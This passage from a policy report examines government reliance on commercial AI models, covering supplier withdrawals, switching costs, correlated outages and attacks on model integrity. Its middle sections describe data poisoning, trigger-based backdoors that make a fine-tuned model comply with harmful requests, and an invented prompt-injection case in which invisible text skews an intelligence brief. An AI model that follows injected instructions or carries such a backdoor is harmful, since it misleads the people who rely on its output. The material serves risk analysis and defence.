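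In October, Steptoe expected the department to press contractors harder to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and from what they deliver to the government. It is not always clear what they would have to remove. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. A program that Claude helped write will run without Claude, but the people who maintain it may have relied on the model to understand it. The National Law Review raises similar questions about a contractor's accounting tool and about other companies' software that includes Claude. Some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether than to work out what they must remove.

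The department faced the same difficulty and chose what the appeals court called a "clean break". Checking each system separately to see where Claude posed a risk would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. An organisation that kept a list of every place where it used a model, and for what, could remove the model first from the few systems where a fault would be dangerous and later from those used to write memos.

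### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, was for approved government cyber defenders and research partners, according to the Estonian news site AM.ee.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, but gave no details of the security concern behind the order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order was an export-control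 directive from the Commerce Department.

The order did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. To cut off only the users it covered, Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality, as ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains. An online service normally has a customer's email address and payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. Company accounts are harder still, because one account may serve thousands of employees of different nationalities. So everyone lost the models, including the cyber defenders for whom Mythos 5 was intended.

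In Anthropic's own products, new sessions switched to the user's chosen default model or to Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. A person starting a new chat might have noticed only a different model name. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Programs that called Fable 5 directly, including those businesses relied on, stopped working until somebody changed them, and Anthropic advised their developers to move to other models.

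Anthropic believed that the government was acting on a report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company said the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government did not publish its reasoning, so this is only Anthropic's account. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, but gave no date, so customers that Friday night could not tell whether to wait or to start rebuilding their software around another model.

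The reaction abroad was mostly about depending on a foreign supplier. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as America and showed the importance of technological sovereignty, AM.ee reports. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Chips in Britain would not have restored access to Fable 5, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. They would help only if Britain also had its own model or the right to keep running someone else's.

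In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, an opinion article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, Roy Ka-Wei Lee called the suspension a warning sign. He imagines a bank customer abroad who is checking a suspicious transaction with an AI assistant when the model behind it is withdrawn. Banks could soften this failure by having their software switch automatically to another model, but the replacement would have to be good enough at checking identities to take over halfway through.

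The June suspension was a mild test. Fable 5 was three days old, so hardly anyone could have cut staff or redesigned a public service around it, and users still had a capable older model.

The two Anthropic cases also show that the effect of a withdrawal depends on who runs the model. Anthropic controlled the machines that ran Fable 5, so it could cut off its customers the same evening. The Pentagon had Claude installed on its own networks, where Anthropic could not reach it, so the department could decide how long to keep using it. A customer that holds a copy is protected from sudden disconnection, but it can still lose updates and support or be legally ordered to stop using the model.

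### Why another model is not a quick replacement

When a model is withdrawn, installing a replacement takes less time than adapting everything that people have fitted to the old one. Language models look interchangeable because they all take text and return text. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and the magazine puts the time at minutes.

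Developers adjust prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do, by trial and error until a particular model gives the result they want. A replacement model may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a benefits office's software asks the model for a claimant's income as a bare number and copies the answer into a form. If the new model puts the number in a sentence, the form rejects the answer, and the fault is easy to find. It would be worse if the new model gave monthly income where the old one gave annual income, because the form would accept the number.

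Replacing a withdrawn model is harder in a workflow, because each step uses the output of the one before. The office has to retest the whole workflow, preferably on old cases with known correct answers. If it never kept such cases, it has to collect them first, when the old model is already gone.

Security approval takes time, largely regardless of the model's quality. On classified networks, Kahn says, even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". There are good reasons to check software before it handles secrets, but the checks also delay a replacement when a department needs one quickly.

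Users also can no longer rely on what they learned about the old model's mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to leave too much to machines), expects a slightly higher risk of it early in a transition. Staff will keep checking for the errors Claude used to make, while its replacement makes different ones.

Replacing a model with a better one can temporarily let more errors through, because staff don't yet know the new model's weak points. In an invented example, the old model gets 50 of every 1,000 summaries wrong and caseworkers catch 40 of those errors, so 10 get through. The new model gets only 30 wrong, but its errors are unfamiliar and caseworkers catch just 10, so 20 get through. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this effect from the Pentagon's migration. Caseworkers should catch more of the errors as they gain experience with the new model. An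 office could speed this up by running both models side by side for a few weeks, unless the old one is withdrawn suddenly.

### Why dependence makes a bad model harder to switch off

Switching costs are a nuisance when a customer changes supplier for commercial reasons, but they become a safety problem when a model turns out to be faulty or an attacker has tampered with it. The customer then has to choose between using a model it doesn't trust and having no model.

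The Pentagon took Claude out of service over about six months while calling the risk it posed an "unacceptable national security threat". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The delay may mean that officials did not believe their own warning. Lin reached much the same conclusion, partly because the department kept negotiating after the designation. But officials who did believe the warning might have acted the same way, because the department was fighting a war with Iran in which, Reuters reported, forces were using Claude, and it had no other AI model running on its classified networks.

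A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is really faulty, $H$ the harm it does each day if it is, and $C$ the daily cost of doing without it. On these terms, switching it off at once is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a faulty model would cost the benefits office $100,000 a day in wrong decisions. If the office still has enough staff to do the work by hand at an extra cost of $2,000 a day, it should switch the model off once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 2%. If it has laid off those staff, and doing without the model would cost $60,000 a day in late payments and emergency help, it should wait until it thinks the chance is above 60%. Nobody is likely to be that sure early in an investigation, so the model keeps running while the investigation continues.

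Heavier use alone doesn't have this effect. An office that uses a model for twice as many decisions may double both $C$ and $H$, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold rises when the office loses its other ways of doing the work, because that raises $C$ without changing $H$. In practice, an office also has options between keeping a suspect model and withdrawing it completely. It could keep using the model to draft letters but not to make benefit decisions or, if it still has enough staff, have them check every answer.

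Users' habits can also delay a model's removal. The staff who put off removing Claude thought it was a good tool caught up in a political quarrel, and they may have been right. But the same attachment would be dangerous if the model had to be removed because an enemy had corrupted it. A corrupted model might work well on nearly everything its users saw, so they would have little reason to believe the warning.

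Wide use can also become an argument against withdrawal. In its June statement, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its main point was that the flaw was minor, and a minor flaw is a poor reason for a recall. But a developer whose model had a more serious flaw could also point to the number of people a recall would disrupt, and the more people used the model, the stronger that argument would sound.

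Withdrawing a model that serves many customers is also difficult because it would harm some of them far more than others. Most could probably use an older version for a week with little harm, while a few might have no safe substitute. In June Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. It would probably find it at least as hard to identify an ambulance control room among its customers, especially if the control room had bought its software from another company. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault may then have to choose between leaving the model running for everyone and cutting off emergency services that it doesn't know it has as customers.

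## How can an attacker corrupt a model that keeps running?

When a benefits office's AI assistant goes down, caseworkers get an error message and start working by hand. If an attacker corrupts the assistant instead, its summaries keep arriving and look normal, so caseworkers have no reason to switch to working by hand. Failover would only start another copy of the same model.

Late discovery also makes the damage harder to repair. Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a day. A two-day outage delays 2,000 claims, and the office knows which ones. If a corrupted assistant causes a wrong decision in 1% of cases and nobody notices for 120 working days, 1,200 of 120,000 decisions will be wrong. That affects fewer claimants than the outage, but the office would have to review all 120,000 cases to find the errors, probably without the assistant's help.

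A language model's answers depend on context and can vary between runs, so, as ARI argues, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model has got worse. Staff may also stop checking. ARI cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the armed forces, which found that human oversight gets worse once an automated system has offered an answer. The review predates today's language models, but their fluent prose seems unlikely to make people more suspicious.

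### What the attacker has to control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the kind of AI, the stage at which the attacker acts, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attack on availability interrupts a service, while an attack on integrity leaves the service running but makes it produce what the attacker wants.

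The table covers five ways to attack a model's integrity. Its last two columns give judgements about the typical case that are not part of the taxonomy.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Stage | What the operator sees | Reach of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | One input, such as an image | In use | An ordinary-looking input and a wrong answer | Usually one decision |
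| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | Slightly worse answers, or nothing unusual | Potentially every user of the model |
| Backdoor | Part of the training data or the weights, and a way to present the trigger | Training, then use | Normal results until the trigger appears | Every service that meets the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model will read | In use | A plausible answer, or an action nobody asked for | Every service that reads the text |
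| Compromised software | An extension, library or update channel | Any time | A model that passes its tests, perhaps with odd entries in the logs | Everyone who installs the software |

The oldest concern is that an attacker will alter a model's inputs. Researchers have changed stop signs so that image-recognition software classifies them as speed limit signs, and have made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. These attacks target predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts things and still accounts for most industrial use of AI. A thief attacks a bank's fraud detector in the same way by making a stolen card's payments look ordinary. The thief can repeat the trick, but each success gets only one payment past one bank.

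Data poisoning affects more systems because it happens before the developer releases the model. Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anybody can publish. If an attacker's text enters the training data, it affects the weights and therefore every application built on the model. An attacker can also change the weights directly, for example by publishing a customised version of a free model and waiting for organisations to download it.

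A backdoor is harder to find than general poisoning because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. If an office tests a new model on 10,000 old cases and the trigger occurs in one request in ten million, the chance that the test includes the trigger is about 0.1%.

The attacker can trigger a backdoor when it will do the most harm, whereas ordinary faults come at random times. For example, an enemy could spread the trigger on the first day of a war, and every service that read it would misbehave at once in a common-cause failure.

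An attacker can get the same effect by compromising the software around a model instead of the model itself. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, and put malicious instructions into the official product. ARI reports that the compromised extension had 964,000 installations, and that the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. An operator has to defend both the model and the software around it, though researchers can sensibly treat the two separately. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, leave ordinary attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity.

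Replacing a corrupted model doesn't fix what it has already produced. If the model wrote software, the flaws it introduced stay in programs that may run for years. ARI warns that such tampering could go unnoticed as long as the software appears to work.

No defence against these attacks is guaranteed to work. Much of modern cryptography has been mathematically proved secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that today's AI algorithms have no such proofs, and that theorists have begun to prove limits on how well some popular defences can work. Engineers mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work in practice, and a better attack may defeat it.

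### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to corrupt a model. This would make the largest models the safest, since they learn from the most text. In one earlier study, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

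That assumption now looks wrong. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) found that 250 documents were enough to corrupt a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training, without further work on the model.

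In tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which should have weakened the attack if the percentage of poisoned text mattered.

| Model size | Poisoned share of training text (250 documents) | Documents needed if 0.1% were the rule |
|---|---|---|
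| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. If so, a growing training set helps the attacker, because it offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a standard source of training data.

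Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a public body would worry about. After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The team poisoned this stage for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so that it complied with harmful requests if they contained the trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused. It scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so a customer who relied on those tests would have accepted it. The same approach worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

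The study does not show that anyone could do this to a leading commercial model. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and an attacker might need more documents for larger models. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training would survive the safety training that follows. Earlier findings are inconclusive. One study found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during the main training. When Souly and colleagues kept training a different poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

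The study also did not test subtler behaviour, such as judging one arms supplier a little too favourably, which users would be slow to notice. Teaching a model to do this might or might not take far more than 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, which favours the defenders. The developer can then search the data and examine the finished model as many times as its resources allow. But a developer that expected an attacker to need 155,000 documents might not have looked for 250.

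### Can anyone prevent prompt injection?

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will later read, such as an email, a web page or a job application. The model may follow them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against expecting a complete fix for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, compares it with an older problem that programmers did solve. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website field meant for something like a name, and the database runs them. Programmers stopped this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command.

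A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as a single stream of text and predicts what should come next. Vassilev and colleagues explain prompt injection the same way. David C concludes that it may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

He does think developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to give priority to its developer's instructions, or by marking which parts of the text are only data. He is less hopeful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

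David C puts more weight on limiting what a successful attack can do. He recommends ordinary software controls outside the model that restrict its actions, whatever it has read. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion between two programmers, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, a benefits assistant could read a claimant's email and draft a reply, but it could not change a payment while doing so, because the claimant can't change one. If the remaining risk is too high, he writes, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

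He gives no figure for how often attacks succeed, and any such figure would mean little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability $s$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If a model resists 99% of attempts, each attempt has a success rate of $s$ = 1%. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about 63% in a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true in practice, because a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones too. Still, an attacker can plant a hundred documents on the web for very little money.

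Repeated attacks leave traces, and David C advises operators to log enough to spot them, including the model's failed attempts to use other software. Logging works less well when a government uses the same commercial model as everyone else, because an attacker can open an ordinary account, practise there and send only the version that works. Some attacks developed on one model also work on others.

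Attackers began using SQL injection in the 1990s, and it caused years of data leaks before peaking around 2010. Better tools have since made it rare. David C fears that organisations will repeat those years by adding AI to most of their software before planning for prompt injection. The comparison may be too hopeful, since programmers had a fix for SQL injection all along and only had to adopt it.

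### From a planted document to a decision

A prompt injection could affect a national decision through intelligence analysis, for example, where agencies already use AI. ARI cites reports that the CIA uses AI to help analyse other countries' plans and has produced its first autonomous intelligence report.

In an invented example, an agency collects 4,000 reports a day about a neighbouring country. A language model reads them and writes a two-page brief, which an analyst checks before it goes to the defence minister. The neighbour has started moving troops to the border by train, and 40 of the day's reports mention some sign of it. The neighbour's spies have put a notice about timetable changes on a railway website that they expect the agency to monitor. In the notice, they have hidden an instruction in invisible text for the model to treat all rail traffic in the region as part of a yearly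 exercise.

An injected instruction can do more damage than a false document because it can change how the model treats the other documents it reads. Spies have long planted false documents, and human analysts have believed some of them. But a false document normally adds only one false report, which an analyst might weigh against 40 true ones.

The agency could catch the attack when it collects the notice. Software could convert each page to the text a person would see on screen, which would remove the invisible instruction but not one written in plain sight, for example in the middle of a long, boring annex.

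If the model receives all 4,000 reports together, one of them can influence how it handles the rest. The agency could instead have the model process each report separately and fill in a fixed form with the date, place and event. Ordinary software would then combine the forms. The planted notice could still corrupt its own form, but not the others. This design needs more computing power and loses some of what makes a language model useful, such as noticing that two reports describe the same train.

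Suppose the agency has done neither. The brief says that rail traffic near the border is consistent with the annual exercise, and it cites three genuine reports that mention trains. The brief would pass a check that every statement has a source. A list of the reports the model left out would reveal more, but it would have thousands of entries.

The analyst now reads a well-written paragraph with real sources. She has an hour before the brief is due, and the last two hundred briefs were fine. Her best protection is to routinely read a random sample of the original reports before she reads the brief. If she reads 100 of the 4,000, she has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 40. If she reads 300, the chance is about 96%. She would also have to notice that the report doesn't fit the brief, which is easier if she has followed the region for years than if the agency hired her to check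 the model's work.

The minister has the last chance to catch the error before deciding not to call up reserves. He could ask whether anyone who doesn't use the system agrees with it. A team that studies satellite photographs by eye would probably have seen the trains. But if that team now starts its day by reading the same brief, its agreement is much weaker evidence that the brief is right.

The error may also spread after the decision. Thapa and colleagues warn that other tools and automated workflows may reuse wrong information, which delays containment. In this example, the agency would file the brief, and the model might read it the next day as trusted background. The planted notice would then still influence the model even after the railway website had removed it. To undo the damage, investigators would need a record of everything the model read and wrote. Without one, they might never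 learn which of the 4,000 documents caused the error.

### Are commercial models fit for defence work?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that commercial foundation models do not meet the standards that armed forces apply to other critical equipment. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

They start from how engineers learned to judge nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the analysis of technological risk, held that experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers then had to show that a given plant, in its particular setting, met the limit.

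Many industries express such limits as safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The limit ranges from between 1% and 10% of the time at level 1 to at most once in 10,000 times at level 4, the strictest. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody has set a comparable limit for foundation models in defence, and that AI companies are in effect choosing one themselves.

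They also think the usual tests of AI can't show that a model meets such a limit. Developers measure models on general benchmarks and ask testers to provoke harmful output, which the developers can then correct. But an aviation authority approves a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and would not approve "vehicles" because they had done well in a range of tasks. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it will summarise intercepted messages correctly. In their account, a US defence task force meant to work out how to evaluate these models also relied on general capabilities, before the department replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments.

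A commercial model and its military version share training data, weights and suppliers, so an attacker who corrupts the commercial supply chain may also corrupt the military version. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. They add that errors can accumulate when one AI system's output feeds another, as when a faulty translation goes into software that recommends targets.

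The main reply is that nobody has to trust the model on its own, because the system around it can make harm rare even when the model makes mistakes. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which an operator limits a model's permissions and connections, keeps a way to reverse its actions and requires a person to approve important steps. David C's advice to restrict what a model can do rests on the same idea.

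The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a model gets 5% of its summaries dangerously wrong, which would be level 1 on the safety scale. An analyst catches 90% of those errors, and a separate check catches 90% of the ones she misses. Dangerous errors then remain in only 0.05% of summaries, which is level 3. But if the second check uses the same model and catches only 20% of what the analyst misses, errors remain in 0.4% of summaries, and the system drops to level 2.

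Both figures are averages over ordinary errors, so they understate the danger of an attack. An attacker who finds a document that defeats both the model and the checks can reuse it, and it may work nearly every time. The checks therefore need to differ from the model and from one another, and operators have to test them against people trying to defeat them. Thapa and colleagues find that researchers often evaluate defences offline, on models they can inspect, whereas infrastructure operators have to run systems continuously without being able to inspect them.

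Khlaaf and Myers West could accept much of this reply. By their account, an operator can reach a level on the safety scale through safeguards around a component as well as through the component itself. They would ask for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is safe enough for one stated use. Layered checks could make a commercial model acceptable, but somebody has to measure how well they work in the actual job.

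A different reply is that delay is dangerous too. In a January 2026 memo quoted by ARI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Khlaaf and Myers West answer that a rushed system full of weaknesses helps the enemy it was supposed to deter. Both could be right about different tasks. A memo-writing tool does little harm if it is late or flawed, but a flawed targeting tool can kill the wrong people.

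Their case against using human performance as a yardstick is less convincing. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, which is a good reason not to approve a model merely because its average error rate is lower than an analyst's. But if the agency doesn't use the model, tired analysts will read only a fraction of the 4,000 reports and will also miss things, and they have no safety integrity level either. When people would otherwise do the work badly or not at all, it seems unreasonable to ignore their performance.

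The argument that AI has only limited roles holds only while those roles stay limited. Thapa and colleagues note that critical infrastructure staff also use unapproved AI tools, which no safeguards cover. Approved roles can also grow. At Army Cyber Command, for example, staff regularly decide which of their agents' tasks a person must still check. A safety case based on a person checking an agent's work no longer applies once the checking stops, so each of these decisions would need its own evidence.

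## Does using several suppliers reduce the risk?

The Pentagon now runs several AI models where it once relied on Claude. This protects it well in a contract dispute with one supplier, because it can keep using the others. But a power failure, an attack or a flaw in training data may affect several suppliers at once. How much a second supplier reduces the risk depends on how likely it is to keep working when the first one fails.

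### The arithmetic of a backup

Suppose a benefits office pays for two AI services, and its software switches to the second as soon as the first fails. Each service is down for a share $q$ of the time. Engineers who study reliability often assume that a share $\beta$ of each service's downtime comes from causes that stop both, and that the rest strikes each service independently. Both services are then down for about this share of the time:

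$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. In the table, $q$ = 0.5%, so each service alone is down for about 44 hours a year.

| Share of downtime with a common cause ($\beta$) | Time a year when both are down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
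| 100% | 44 hours |

Even with $\beta$ at 10%, the second service cuts the office's downtime by about nine tenths. But nearly all of the remaining 4.6 hours come from shared causes. A third supplier exposed to the same causes would cut only about ten minutes a year, while halving $\beta$ would cut more than two hours. An office with two suppliers therefore gains more from finding out what they have in common than from hiring a third.

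The formula holds only if switching always works. If switching fails one time in ten, the office loses about four more hours a year. If the office's own network and main application are each down 0.1% of the time, it also loses about 17 hours a year, regardless of how many models it can choose from.

No one seems to have published a value of $\beta$ for AI suppliers, and it must vary with the kind of failure. It is close to zero for a contract dispute. For a foreign government that uses two American models, it would be close to one if the US government restricted exports of all advanced models.

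### One failure a year, or a hundred at once

Suppose 100 agencies each face a 1% chance a year that their AI system fails badly. The expected number of agency failures is one a year, whether they use 100 separate systems or share one. If the separate systems fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}\approx 7.6\times10^{-8}$$

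which is less than one in ten million. With one shared system, all 100 agencies fail together with probability 1%.

The shared system would probably have the better record for a long time. It has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, while the separate systems would produce about ten failures in that time. A minister who compared the two records might well conclude that sharing was safer.

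The worst year matters more than the average if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If ten failures do exactly ten times the harm of one, the two arrangements are equally bad. Usually harm grows faster than that, because agencies in trouble can't borrow staff or computers from neighbours that have also failed. If it grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is about 2 units a year with separate systems and 100 with a shared one. The shared system would have to fail about fifty times less often to bring its expected harm down to the same level.

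When 100 agencies all hold a copy of the same confidential file, it is safer on one shared system than on 100 separate ones, because a thief needs to break into only one of the separate systems to steal it. If each system independently has a 1% chance of being broken into each year, the yearly chance of losing the file is 63% with separate systems and 1% with a shared one.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

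ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages at any one of them are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The start times for Claude and Grok in the table come from CircleID, and most of the rest come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok's end time is its start time plus the three hours and 37 minutes that eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives for the outage.

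| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

For at least 34 minutes, some users of all three services had trouble at the same time. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a log kept by the university's IT office, shows that the office had already confirmed trouble with OpenAI's services when it added, at 11:29 local time, that Claude was having problems too. Anyone there who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning might still have had trouble. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several developers, also had trouble and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew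 Over 340,000 Reports*.

Google's Gemini may have been a usable alternative. Some users reported errors, but Google never confirmed a general outage. It did report trouble with newly created keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call a model. An office that already had a Gemini account could probably have switched to it, but one that signed up that morning may have had trouble with its new key.

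A single fault in Memphis may have stopped both Grok and Claude, which would explain part of the overlap. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, said the Memphis outage had also affected its "compute partners" (Bell, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic is one of its customers there, having agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). Neither company has confirmed a shared cause, and Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that failed. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, but the companies may have noticed the problem at different times.

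Nothing public connects OpenAI's routing error with Memphis. Users who left Claude and Grok may have added to the load on ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour later, but OpenAI did not mention a surge in traffic. The timing could also be chance. If each of the three services had 20 three-hour outages a year, starting at random times, all three would overlap about once in 350 years. If the outages all fell within the same 2,000 working hours a year, when demand is high and engineers make most of their changes, all three would overlap about once in 19 years. On these invented figures, pure coincidence would be surprising, but much less so if Memphis accounts for two of the three outages.

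A similar overlap occurred two years earlier, in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity has used other developers' models as well as its own, so it was not a fully independent third service.

CircleID points out that when a customer's only fallback is a rival AI service and both fail at once, the customer is in much the same position whether or not the failures share a cause. This is true during the outage, but the cause matters afterwards because the customer can avoid relying on a shared data centre, although it can do little to prevent coincidental failures.

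### What rival suppliers share

Competing AI companies increasingly rent computers from one another. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes Anthropic using the Colossus and Colossus II sites while SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic has since agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google has also contracted to rent SpaceX's computers from October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. A customer who pairs Claude with Grok, or later perhaps Gemini with either, may be paying two suppliers for the use of machines in the same building.

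Sharing benefits each company. Anthropic also has an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, and it uses Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Because Anthropic uses machines in so many places, it is less likely to lose all of them at once. Renting from a rival can therefore lower $q$ for Claude while raising $\beta$ for a customer who uses both Claude and Grok.

It also creates a new way to lose a model. According to the prospectus that Willison quotes, either SpaceX or Anthropic could end their agreements on 90 days' notice. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's own prospectus warns that the large cloud companies compete with it and might favour their own models when they allocate computing power. A government could sign a careful contract with an AI developer and still depend on a company it has no contract with.

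Shared dependence on chips is a more distant reason that several suppliers could fail together. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic names its dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant weakness, and most of its rivals share that dependence. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an opinion essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a faster danger in which a fault or security hole in the software that runs Nvidia's chips disables models from many developers at once. The essay does not estimate how likely this is. Google's and Amazon's own chip designs give some protection against an Nvidia fault, but TSMC makes those chips too.

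Insurers have begun to worry that so much depends on so few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of foundation model deployments. An insurer can cover scattered accidents out of everyone's premiums, but it may go bankrupt if thousands of customers claim for the same failure on the same day. The paper suggests that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by an AI provider's failure. An agency that counts on insurance to pay for such an outage should therefore check its policy.

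A buyer can reduce some of this sharing. If an office uses models from two developers through the same cloud company, it can move one of them to another cloud so that a failure at the first company doesn't disable both. To do this, the office needs to know where each service runs, and providers don't always tell customers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A monoculture is a state in which many users rely on the same or nearly identical systems. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a uniform crop, as when a fungus destroyed part of the American corn harvest in 1970. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved that a monoculture can do harm even when no system fails.

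In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets whoever the algorithm ranked second. If the firms rank the candidates separately, the second firm may find an excellent candidate whom the first missed.

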